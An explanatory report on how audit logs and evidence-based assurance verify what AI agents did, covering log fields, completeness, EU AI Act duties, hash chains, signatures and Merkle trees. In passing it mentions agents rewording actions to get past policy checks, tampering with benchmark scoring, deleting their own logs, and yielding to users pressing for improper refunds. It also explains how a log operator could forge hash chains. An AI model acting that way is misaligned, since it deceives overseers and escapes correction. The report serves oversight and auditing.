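# Audit logs and evidence-based assurance for AI systems that take actions: what each establishes and where each falls short

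## Logs, evidence and assurance: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, taking some of its steps without a person's instruction. Agents now send emails, change databases and run code for companies and individuals. The usual way to find out what an agent did is to check a log, which is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as it runs. Evidence-based assurance starts with a stated claim about the agent, such as "a person approves every external email", and an examiner then tests the evidence for and against that claim.

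Audit logs and evidence-based assurance overlap because logs supply much of the evidence that an examiner of an agent will see. So far, regulation has dealt more with logs than with assurance. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, a duty that starts in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim, as Zhao points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

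### One email, from request to delivery

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email itself. To act, it makes a tool call, which is a request, in a fixed format, to run a named tool with particular arguments. The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes its tool calls to other systems and usually writes its log. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results". Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, client software invokes a tool by sending a "tools/call" message.

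Writers differ over what counts as part of an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "agent" for the model plus everything around it that lets it act. In that sense, an "agent log" (a phrase Zhao also uses) is in practice a log that the harness writes.

Zhao follows a firm whose agent may read one folder of documents, summarize it and email documents out. (Zhao constructed the case for teaching; no agent ran.) Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards, describe the general loop between user, agent, model and tool. Put together, the path of one email looks like this:

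1. The user asks, in a chat interface, for a document to go to an outside lawyer. The interface can record the request and any confirmation the user clicks.
2. The harness sends the request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The company hosting the model can record the exchange.
3. The model replies with a tool call that names the email tool, a recipient and an attachment. The harness can record it.
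4. The harness asks an authorization server for a grant, a permission stating what the agent may do and within what limits. The user signs in and approves, and the server can record who approved what, and when.
5. The harness runs the tool, which passes the message to the firm's mail gateway, the server that every external email must go through. The gateway delivers the message and can record the recipient, the time and a fingerprint of the attachment that it computes for itself.
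6. The gateway's response travels back through the harness to the model, which tells the user that the email has gone. The harness can record the response.

So at least five components could keep a log: the interface, the model's host, the harness, the authorization server and the gateway. The recipient's mail server probably keeps an entry too, but the firm can hardly count on obtaining it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and outside services each record their own part, with a shared identifier linking the entries.

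Agent software does not come with separate logs by default. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. Zhao's firm is better equipped because it has separate server and gateway logs.

### What an entry contains

Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a log as a set of entries, each holding information about one event, where an event is any observable occurrence in a computing asset. Here is an entry the harness might write for the email, adapted from one of Zhao's with a recipient and a result filled in:

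```
time:        2026-03-04 10:02:14 UTC
identifier:  tx-19
actor:       doc-agent/2.4.1, on behalf of user:alvarez
tool:        send_email
arguments:   to counsel@example.org; attachment 9f2c...
authority:   grant g-5531, from as.example-firm.com
result:      accepted by mail gateway
```

The time comes from the harness's clock. In Zhao's case, the authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. The three times were recorded separately and are in the right order, which matters when a policy requires approval before sending. The identifier lets a reader match this entry to those in other systems.

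The actor field names both the software and the person it acts for. An account name alone may not identify who acted. Later in the case, the gateway records an email from the agent's account that the harness never logged. A person might have used the same account, so nobody can tell from the gateway's entry who sent it.

Arguments are the details that specify what the action does, here the recipient and the attachment. Many logs leave them out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also proves that if a policy depends on a certain field, and no relevant entry contains that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds.

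The authority field identifies the permission behind the action. The entry may be a grant from an authorization server or a click on "confirm" in the chat window, which is weaker. Kasselman and colleagues state that such confirmations do not by themselves constitute authorization, and require the harness to tie them to a verifiable grant.

An action's result is easy to leave out of a log. Without it, a reader can tell that the agent tried to send an email but not whether the email was sent. Neither Zhao's sample entries nor the sample action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz has a field for the result, and Kasselman and colleagues omit it from their minimum list of audit fields. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does call for developers to capture outputs and outcomes, along with inputs, parameters and the agent's reasoning. Even a recorded result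 may be only the agent's own claim. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its session by reporting a successful booking, when the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Audit trails, and three properties a log can have

An audit trail is a log kept so that someone else can later check who did what, when and with what authority. Under one of the definitions in NIST's glossary, it is a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the events surrounding an operation from start to finish. Accurate entries don't meet that definition if relevant events are missing. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. The log omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked, a retry with altered content and a person's approval of the second attempt. An auditor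 who sees only this log cannot tell whether the email was routine or the agent had reworded it to get past the check.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and defines an audit record as one that is complete by construction and protected so that later alteration can be detected. By that definition, a log stream that is only tagged "compliance" is not an audit trail. These properties are a reasonable design goal, but including them in the definition makes it harder to discuss whether a given log has them, which is what people disagree about, so it is better to keep the definition separate from the properties.

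Suppose an agent sent four emails in March.

| Property | Meaning | A log that has it and lacks the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the recorded entries since the system wrote them. | The harness enters two of the four emails plus one it never sent, and nobody touches the file afterwards. |
| Completeness | The log received an entry for every relevant event. | All four emails appear, along with a fifth that the agent never sent, and an administrator later alters a timestamp. |
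| Occurrence | Every recorded event really happened. | The harness enters only three of the four emails, an administrator later deletes one of those entries, and the two that remain are genuine. |

The split between occurrence and completeness comes from financial auditing. Zhao notes that the international standard ISA 315 treats them as separate things to test. Dai and colleagues make a similar division when they sort errors in records into omission, fabrication and rewriting. Omission damages completeness, and fabrication damages occurrence. Rewriting can damage either integrity or occurrence, depending on when it happens. Changing an entry after it is written damages integrity. But if the harness writes "test passed" when a test fails, the entry keeps its integrity and fails on occurrence, because the event it describes never took place.

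The properties also call for different checks. With the right construction, such as a hash chain that ties each entry to the one before, an examiner can test integrity largely from the log and a fingerprint of it held elsewhere. Completeness needs a source outside the log. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, shows why with a simple ratio:

C = M / N

C is M/N, where N is the number of events that should appear in the log and M is the number of those with a validated record. If the gateway counts four emails and the harness logged three of them, C is 3/4. If the examiner instead takes N from the harness's log, N is also three, so C is 1 even though an email is missing. Brömme adds that even a correctly measured C of 1 doesn't prove the log is complete, because N includes only the events that somebody thought to expect.

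### From entries to claims

In evidence-based assurance, an examiner, preferably an independent one, tests evidence against criteria fixed beforehand to reach a conclusion about a stated claim. Its parts are easiest to see in Zhao's case, whose structure comes from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work.

The firm publicly claims that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check this claim because it specifies no period, policy or record. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. The policy's criteria are that each such email must fall within a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and that a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. The evidence consists of the harness's log, the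 authorization server's log of grants and the gateway's log of deliveries. Before opening any of these logs, the examiner agrees with the firm on how to judge the claim from them. The examiner then concludes that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is not enough to decide it.

The new claim doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows one approval for a whole batch of documents. A customer who relied on the original sentence might feel they got less than they were promised.

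The word "assurance" has no settled meaning either. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it for a combination of checks on an organisation's processes and on the technology, and prefers it to "audit" because it suggests continuing improvement and sounds less like punishment after a failure. This report uses a narrower core meaning, which is a claim and a test of that claim.

A second email, tx-23, which the agent sent to a press address on 6 March, shows the difference between reading a log and testing a claim. The harness logged a confirmation in the chat interface under the user's account, and the gateway logged a delivery with a matching attachment. Both entries are accurate, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period in question, contains no grant that covers the email. This single message therefore contradicts the claim about March. Supporting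 the claim would take far more work, because the examiner would have to match every relevant delivery in March to a valid grant.

Some claims depend on facts that an ordinary log does not record, however many entries it has. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a bare log that shows which actions occurred, when, and whether the system permitted them. Such a log may show that the agent sent something, but not whether the content was protected data, whether the channel led outside the organisation, or whether a human with the authority to stop the action had time to do so.

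Assurance cannot make up for missing records, though. Zhao supposes that the server's log for one hour was lost in a storage migration. The examiner can then only report that the email from that hour is undecidable and name the record that would have settled it. No record in the case, however good, shows what the user understood when approving the grant.

### Four positions

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about how much proof an agent's operator should have to produce. Four positions cover most of the ground:

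- Well-kept logs are enough, because an organisation that records the right events in sufficient detail, and keeps and reviews them, can investigate incidents and show how its systems behaved, which are uses that Scarfone and Souppaya list for logs.
- Logs must be tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect later changes to the entries, as Kasselman and colleagues require of audit records.
- Records must come from a second party, because, in the argument of Dai and colleagues, someone who was not there cannot check an account that rests only on its writer's word.
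- Only tested claims count, since on Zhao's view nobody can check a claim about an agent until it names its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and their writers.

They differ most on completeness, specifically on how anyone would find out about an event that the harness never logged. They also differ on what investigators need to reconstruct an incident, and on what a court or an auditor should accept from a company that wrote its own record. Much of this depends on whom the reader has reason to doubt. An engineer looking for a bug in the firm's own agent worries about missing fields and lost files, and has little cause to suspect forgery. A customer in a dispute with that firm has to consider that the firm wrote the log and also gains from what is in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz design for the customer's situation and treat the agent as untrusted, but they concede that their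 architecture fails if the operators of all the roles collude, or if an outside service refuses to record what happened.

An operator can combine all four. Zhao's firm does this. Its harness log is signed and hash-chained, its gateway keeps a separate record, and the examiner tests both against a fixed claim. Brömme warns that broader capture improves reconstruction but creates privacy and retention problems, and that extra signatures and reviews slow the work down. The dispute is therefore over what each measure is enough for. A firm whose agent only drafts internal summaries may sensibly adopt far fewer measures than one whose agent moves money.

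## The case for well-kept conventional logs

A conventional log is a file or database table that the operator's software writes. The operator can edit or delete the entries, and no outside party keeps a copy. The case for such logs is largely practical. Security teams have relied on them for decades, and regulators and standards bodies have mostly based their requirements on them.

Logging adds little to the time an agent takes to run. Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a program from their own research group that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. They report a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. An ordinary log entry needs neither the policy check nor the signature, so it should take even less time.

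Logs also cover routine operation, including parts nobody has thought to ask about yet. The harness records every call, whereas an examiner might test one claim about one month. Engineers can also use the entries immediately. If a customer-service agent starts issuing forty refunds a minute, an alert on the log can reach someone while the agent is still running.

The other methods also depend on a log. A hash chain protects only the entries that the harness wrote and cannot add detail they lack. An examiner who tests a claim will spend much of their time reading logs.

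Most of the case for conventional logs assumes that whoever reads them trusts the operator. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an essay posted on a European Commission forum, objects that a regulator or an injured customer can read an operator's log but has no way to check it, and that a longer log is no easier to check. Its author promotes a signed-receipt tool, but the objection holds regardless of the tool.

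### Keeping a log well

Scarfone and Souppaya define log management as generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data. Their guide has been a draft since October 2023. NIST is still addressing comments on it, and NIST's *Log Management* page lists a 2006 guide as the final version. The draft covers only planning, so operators have to look elsewhere for specifics. One source of logging guidance for AI agents is Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*. Amazon sells several of the products the page recommends, but most of the advice would work with any software.

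Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers, looks up their records in a database and issues refunds. To keep a good log, the retailer would do roughly the following:

1. Choose the events. The retailer can start from questions that people may ask later, such as who approved a refund, and list the events that would answer them: tool calls, approvals, refused calls, retries, hand-offs to staff. AWS warns against logging only errors, since nobody can reconstruct a sequence from its failures alone. The list should include expected events that fail to happen, such as an approval that never arrives. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization, counts these as events too.
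2. Record the arguments and result of each tool call. For a refund, these are the order, the amount and the payment system's response. Developers may have to switch this on. In late 2025, the agent conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for tracing software, treated both as opt-in fields because they can contain sensitive data.
3. Attach shared identifiers to every entry. AWS's recommended fields include separate identifiers for the trace (one run from start to finish), the session and the agent. OpenTelemetry divides a trace into timed steps called spans and links each span to the one that started it, so a reader can follow a refund back to the request behind it.
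4. Synchronise the clocks. In Zhao's email case, the user approved the email four seconds before the gateway delivered it. If the authorization server's clock had run five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come after the delivery, and a compliant email would have looked like a violation.
5. Send entries to a central store as the agent runs. If they stay on the agent's machine, a crash can destroy them, and an agent with permission to run code might delete them.
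6. Limit access. The harness needs permission to add entries but not to change them. Ideally, the people who run the agent cannot delete its log.
7. Set retention periods by purpose. AWS suggests 7–14 days for debugging logs, 30–90 days for operational logs and 1–7 years for compliance logs.
8. Review the entries. AWS recommends preparing common queries in advance so that investigators don't have to write them during an incident. The retailer also needs alerts, and a named person who responds to them. Reviews will turn up missing events, which should go back into the list from step 1.

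Even a careful operator may focus too much on the software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If a manager approves two hundred refunds in five minutes, the log will contain two hundred valid approvals, and a reader would have to check the times to suspect that the manager had not considered the refunds.

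### Legal duties to log

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, where logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

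Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers how a system is built, while Articles 19 and 26(6) cover keeping its logs. Article 19 applies to providers, and Article 26(6), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A deployer that put all its agent logs in AWS's 30–90 day tier would therefore break the rule. Because each company must keep only the logs under its control, there may be no single company that has to keep the whole record when one firm builds an agent and another runs it on a third firm's servers.

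These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Many agents fall into neither group. For example, the Act probably does not require logging for an office assistant that emails documents.

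The delay came partly from missing technical standards. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two logging standards now in preparation fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, supplies the technical content, and prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard from CEN, builds on it and connects it to the Act. By June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only a standard on quality management had come out by October, and the rest were still in development. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

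The drafts largely support the conventional approach. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the international draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It covers errors in some detail, including retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, but imposes no fixed format. CEN's draft is more demanding. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how a system functioned to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, which is close to testing a claim. The draft also uses "integrity" to mean both accuracy and completeness, so a log with missing entries would lack integrity even if nobody had altered it.

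An older comparison is Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which governs how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients, keep their records. Until a 2022 amendment, firms that stored records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now use a system with an audit trail instead. Here "audit trail" means only a time-stamped history of every change or deletion, including who made it, from which the firm can recreate the original record.

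The SEC's choice lends some support to conventional logging, because a regulator with long experience of disputed records accepts storage that staff can edit, provided the system tracks the edits. Many ordinary logs do not meet that condition. Both options also apply only after the firm has stored a record. If a broker's agent emails a client and the firm never captures the message, even unerasable storage will not show that it is missing.

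### What an auditor needs from the entries

Neither the Act nor the SEC's storage options tell an operator whether the log of a particular agent contains enough information. Nian and colleagues propose a way to assess this. In their account, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether the agent complied with a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on one property, or "dimension", of the agent's records.

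| Dimension | Auditor's question | A failure in the retailer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | An entry shows a refund but not the amount. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked. |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | Refunds over €100 need approval, but no entry has an approval field. |
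| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the agent that paid the refund but not the agent that delegated the task. |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can change an amount without leaving a trace. |

The paper gives each dimension two measures. For action recoverability, one is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the other is the share of required fields that survive for each recorded action. The two can come apart. Suppose the retailer has a rule that the agent may look up only the customer it is chatting with. During a chat with customer 4471, the harness writes this entry:

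```
time:      2026-05-12 10:14:07 UTC
trace:     8c1f
agent:     support-agent/3.2
chat with: customer 4471
tool:      query_customers
status:    ok
```

The entry is accurate, but it leaves out the query and the data returned. The harness would have written the same entry whether the agent looked up customer 4471 or swapped two digits and opened the file of customer 4417.

If the harness logs every database call this way, the log covers 100% of the calls. If an auditor needs eight fields to reconstruct a call (these six plus the query and the returned data), the log has 75% of the fields. Even with these high scores, the auditor cannot check any lookup against the rule without the two missing fields.

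This is the paper's proposition about missing fields at work. In symbols, if a log L contains steps relevant to a rule π, but none of them records a field that π requires, then:

π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the question is undecidable from the log. Suppose the retailer also limits the agent to fifty database calls per chat, allows calls only during opening hours, and forbids it to read stored card numbers. An auditor could use this log, as long as it is complete, to check the number and timing of calls, but not the rules about card numbers and the right customer. Two of the four rules are therefore decidable, which gives a score of 0.5 on the paper's measure of policy checkability.

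Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". It is useful as a warning that someone has to compare each rule with the log's fields before the agent starts work, because nobody can recover an unrecorded query from the log afterwards. They judge that many existing agent systems omit such fields. Other evidence may sometimes fill the gap. For example, the database may keep its own log of queries, or the permission settings may show that the agent's account could not read card numbers.

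The framework handles only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It cannot handle a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone would have to interpret the content. The paper gives no guidance on what score is good enough for a given use, and it does not report a complete audit using the framework.

The paper presents its framework partly as a reply to people who think tracing tools and dashboards are enough. One example is a dashboard that shows prompts and tool names but omits approvals and the identity of callers. A supporter of conventional logs can accept nearly all of this criticism, since a well-kept log would record those things. The remaining disagreement is over evidence integrity. On the paper's scale from 0 to 3, a log that staff can silently edit scores 0 and append-only storage scores 1, while the higher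 levels need hash chains or signatures. The paper treats integrity as the basis for the other four dimensions. That seems too strong for an operator investigating its own agent's mistakes, because an editable log with the right fields will usually be far more useful than a signed one without them.

### What logs add to the evaluation of agents

Some of the best evidence for the value of ordinary logs comes from testing agents before release. Benchmarks usually report only whether an agent passed or failed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can mislead. An agent may pass by finding the answer online or tampering with the scoring code, or fail because a tool is broken. Two agents may also fail the same programming task, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire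 branch of the code, which is a very different risk to anyone who plans to deploy them.

They tested this on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written policy. They measured the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all five attempts, averaged over the tasks. They searched the logs of 13 models for suspicious patterns, such as tasks that almost no agent passed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then judged from the logs whether the benchmark had graded the answers correctly, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Half the tasks were faulty. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

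That increase is mostly arithmetic. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% over the remaining 25 is 10, so the agents had scored close to zero on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that were merely very hard would have produced the same jump. The conclusion therefore depends on the manual check, which is more credible because another group had independently found many of the same faults.

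The logs also showed differences that the scores did not. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal overall scores, but on these tasks GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the difference would still matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

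Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody can judge whether an agent cheated on an evaluation unless the log includes the full instructions it received. Evaluation is an easy setting for logs in one respect, because the evaluators run the harness themselves and have little reason to doubt its logs.

### Objections to honest logs

Some objections apply even when the operator is honest and nobody has tampered with anything. One is that an agent can take thousands of actions and produce millions of words of reasoning in a single task, and storing all of it for years would be expensive. Supporters of logging reply that operators don't need to keep everything for the same length of time. The retailer could delete the model's intermediate text after two weeks and keep approvals, tool calls and results for years. Nian and colleagues similarly suggest choosing fields based on the policies an auditor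 will have to check. This works well for rules the retailer already has, but less well for a question nobody foresaw, since the answer may have been in the deleted text.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the arguments and results that make a log useful are often personal data. AWS advises removing such data before an entry is stored, since every later use of the log would otherwise raise data-protection concerns. But if the retailer removes customer numbers, an auditor again cannot check its rule about looking up the right customer. The retailer could instead replace each number with a code that is always the same for the same customer. An auditor could then check that the customer in the chat matches the one in the query without learning who the customer was. Codes would not help an auditor check whether an email revealed someone's medical details, because the auditor would need to read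 the email. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as possible remedies, but acknowledge that they have not established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

Retention periods are also hard to set, because EU data-protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, whereas the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen treats six months as a baseline for planning retention schedules, but that may be too short for some harms. A job applicant might learn only years later that a recruitment system had been rejecting people unfairly. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft requires logs to be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. This is sensible, but an operator can hardly know in advance how long that will take. In practice, the operator can keep a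 small set of entries for longer and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains.

Finally, many logs go unread. Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is still uncommon in evaluation because it takes time and money, and because evaluators face few consequences for skipping it. They propose investing in tools that would make it cheaper and developing community norms that would encourage it. Language models can also do much of the reading, as they did in the airline study. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still read transcripts competently. They recommend checking the model's judgments against human labels on a separate set of transcripts. The retailer could have a model read every refund conversation while staff review a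 sample.

An unread log can help an investigator after a complaint, but it will not alert anyone while the agent is making mistakes. Storing logs is also not enough to comply with the EU AI Act for high-risk systems, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, in addition to the human oversight that Article 14 provides for.

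## Tamper-evident logs: how they work and what they prove

Conventional logs are easy to edit, and this matters most in a dispute. Suppose the retailer also sells goods for outside sellers and deducts refunds from what it owes them. Its contract requires a manager to approve any refund over €100. A seller complains that the agent refunded €900 of the seller's money without approval. The retailer holds the only log, and it could win the dispute by adding a manager's name to one entry.

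Cryptographic protection is meant to make it detectable if the retailer alters or destroys log records, since nobody can practically stop a dishonest operator from doing so to records in its own custody, as Crosby and Wallach (2009) note in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. It also helps an honest retailer answer a false accusation that it doctored the log.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

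Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone overwrite old ones. Its strictest form is physical. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* lists write-once disks and paper printouts, and mentions an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The paper points out that only this kind of hardware can prevent deletion, while cryptography can only reveal it. Commercial write-once appliances are more convenient, but a reader has to trust that the appliance works correctly and that the retailer used it. A seller who receives a copy of the log cannot tell from the file what kind of storage it came from.

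A hash chain puts some of the evidence in the file itself. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

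Here e_i is entry i and h_i is its hash. The table shows four refunds, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. In the last column, the retailer has changed "approved by: nobody" to "approved by: manager" in entry 2.

| i | Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund €40 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund €900, approved by: nobody | b204 | 58c9 |
| 3 | Refund €25 | 49fa | e017 |
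| 4 | Refund €60 | d36b | 1f82 |

If the retailer edits the entry but not the stored hashes, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 58c9 where the file has b204. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also causes a mismatch.

But the hash function is public and involves no secret, so the retailer can recompute hashes 2 to 4 and store them in the last column, and the edited log will pass every check. Cutting the log short is even easier, because the first three entries still form a valid chain after the retailer deletes entry 4. On its own, a chain reveals only accidental damage and careless editing. To detect deliberate changes like these, somebody outside the retailer has to know that the log once had four entries and ended in d36b.

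### Signatures and forward integrity

A signer creates a digital signature from the content and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. If the harness signs every entry, an intruder without the private key can no longer rewrite the chain undetected, but the retailer still can because it owns the key.

A signature can still be evidence against the party that made it. Suppose the seller received a signed copy of hash d36b on the day of the refunds. If the retailer later produces a signed log whose fourth hash is 1f82, the seller has two contradictory statements that the retailer cannot plausibly deny making. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes this as making misbehaviour "undeniable".

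An intruder who steals the signing key can rewrite old entries as well as new ones. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed this problem with a method that destroys each key after use. The property it provides is now called forward integrity. In outline, the scheme works like this:

1. Before logging starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A_0.
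2. For entry j, the logging machine extends a hash chain and uses key A_j to compute an authentication code over the newest hash. Nobody can produce a valid code without the key.
3. The machine computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

The hash function that generates the keys cannot feasibly be reversed, so an intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds key A_501 but cannot recover the keys for entries 1 to 500. The intruder can delete those entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute every key and detect the damage. When a log is finished, the logging machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so an intruder who later cuts off the end of the log cannot write a new closing entry.

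Entries written after the break-in have no protection, and the trusted machine detects a deletion only when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey treat the frequency of contact as adjustable. If they expected attackers to take over a machine once a minute, they would have it send its entries at least once or twice a minute.

The scheme works much better against hackers than against the machine's owner, because it depends on the software erasing each key. A dishonest retailer could have its software keep a copy of A_0 and use it months later to forge the whole log. The trusted machine also has A_0, so it could forge entries too. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the party running the log may be dishonest from the first entry.

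### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, whoever keeps the log has to send data for every entry between it and the latest hash. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach put the size of that data at about 800 MB. Their alternative, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, use an example with seven entries. In the version below, each letter is a hash of whatever is directly beneath it:

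```
                root
             /        \
           k            l
         /   \        /   \
        g     h      i     j
       / \   / \    / \    |
      a   b c   d  e   f   |
      |   | |   |  |   |   |
entry 1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry 4 is there, the retailer sends the entry and the hashes c, g and l. The seller hashes the entry to get d, then combines c and d to get h, g and h to get k, and k and l to get the root. If the result matches a root the seller already holds, entry 4 is in that log and nobody has changed it.

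Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes. The manual for Quipu-Log, an open-source logging tool, gives the same figure for a million records.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without changing it. Suppose the seller saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. When the log has seven entries, the retailer sends only l, and the seller checks that k and l combine to give the new root. If the retailer had edited entry 2 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to k and the check would fail. A consistency proof needs at most about one hash per level of the tree, plus one.

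Crosby and Wallach also extend the tree so that the retailer can prove that a search result is complete. Each branch stores the largest refund below it. When the seller asks for all refunds over €100, the retailer can skip a branch by showing that its maximum is €100 or less, and the seller can check that no refund over €100 is missing. This works only for refunds in the log, and only if whoever submitted each entry gave the right amount.

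Maintaining a tree takes little computation. On 2009 hardware, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second using one processor core, and 10,500 a second when it did not compute the signatures itself. But the retailer can rebuild a tree just as it can rebuild a chain. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, because the operator can then change anything under that root. They require every root to have some chance of being audited and at least one auditor to be honest.

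### Timestamps, checkpoints and split views

A checkpoint is a short fingerprint of the log at one moment, held by someone who does not control the log. *Halo-record* (2026), Zorz's article about an open-source logging tool, describes an outside witness that stores only the count of records and the latest hash. A seller who held "4, d36b" would detect both the edited approval and a missing fourth refund.

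The retailer can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint. If it sends a checkpoint every midnight, it can alter the day's entries until then. Checkpoints also cannot restore a log that the retailer destroys. The seller can show that four entries existed but not what they contained.

In a related service, the retailer sends a hash of an entry to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The result proves that the entry existed by that time, so the retailer cannot write an approval in June and pass it off as one from March. A reader has to trust the authority's clock and key. The authority knows nothing about the refund, so it cannot tell whether the entry is true. If only the retailer keeps the timestamps, it could also have two versions of the log stamped in March and later produce whichever one suits it.

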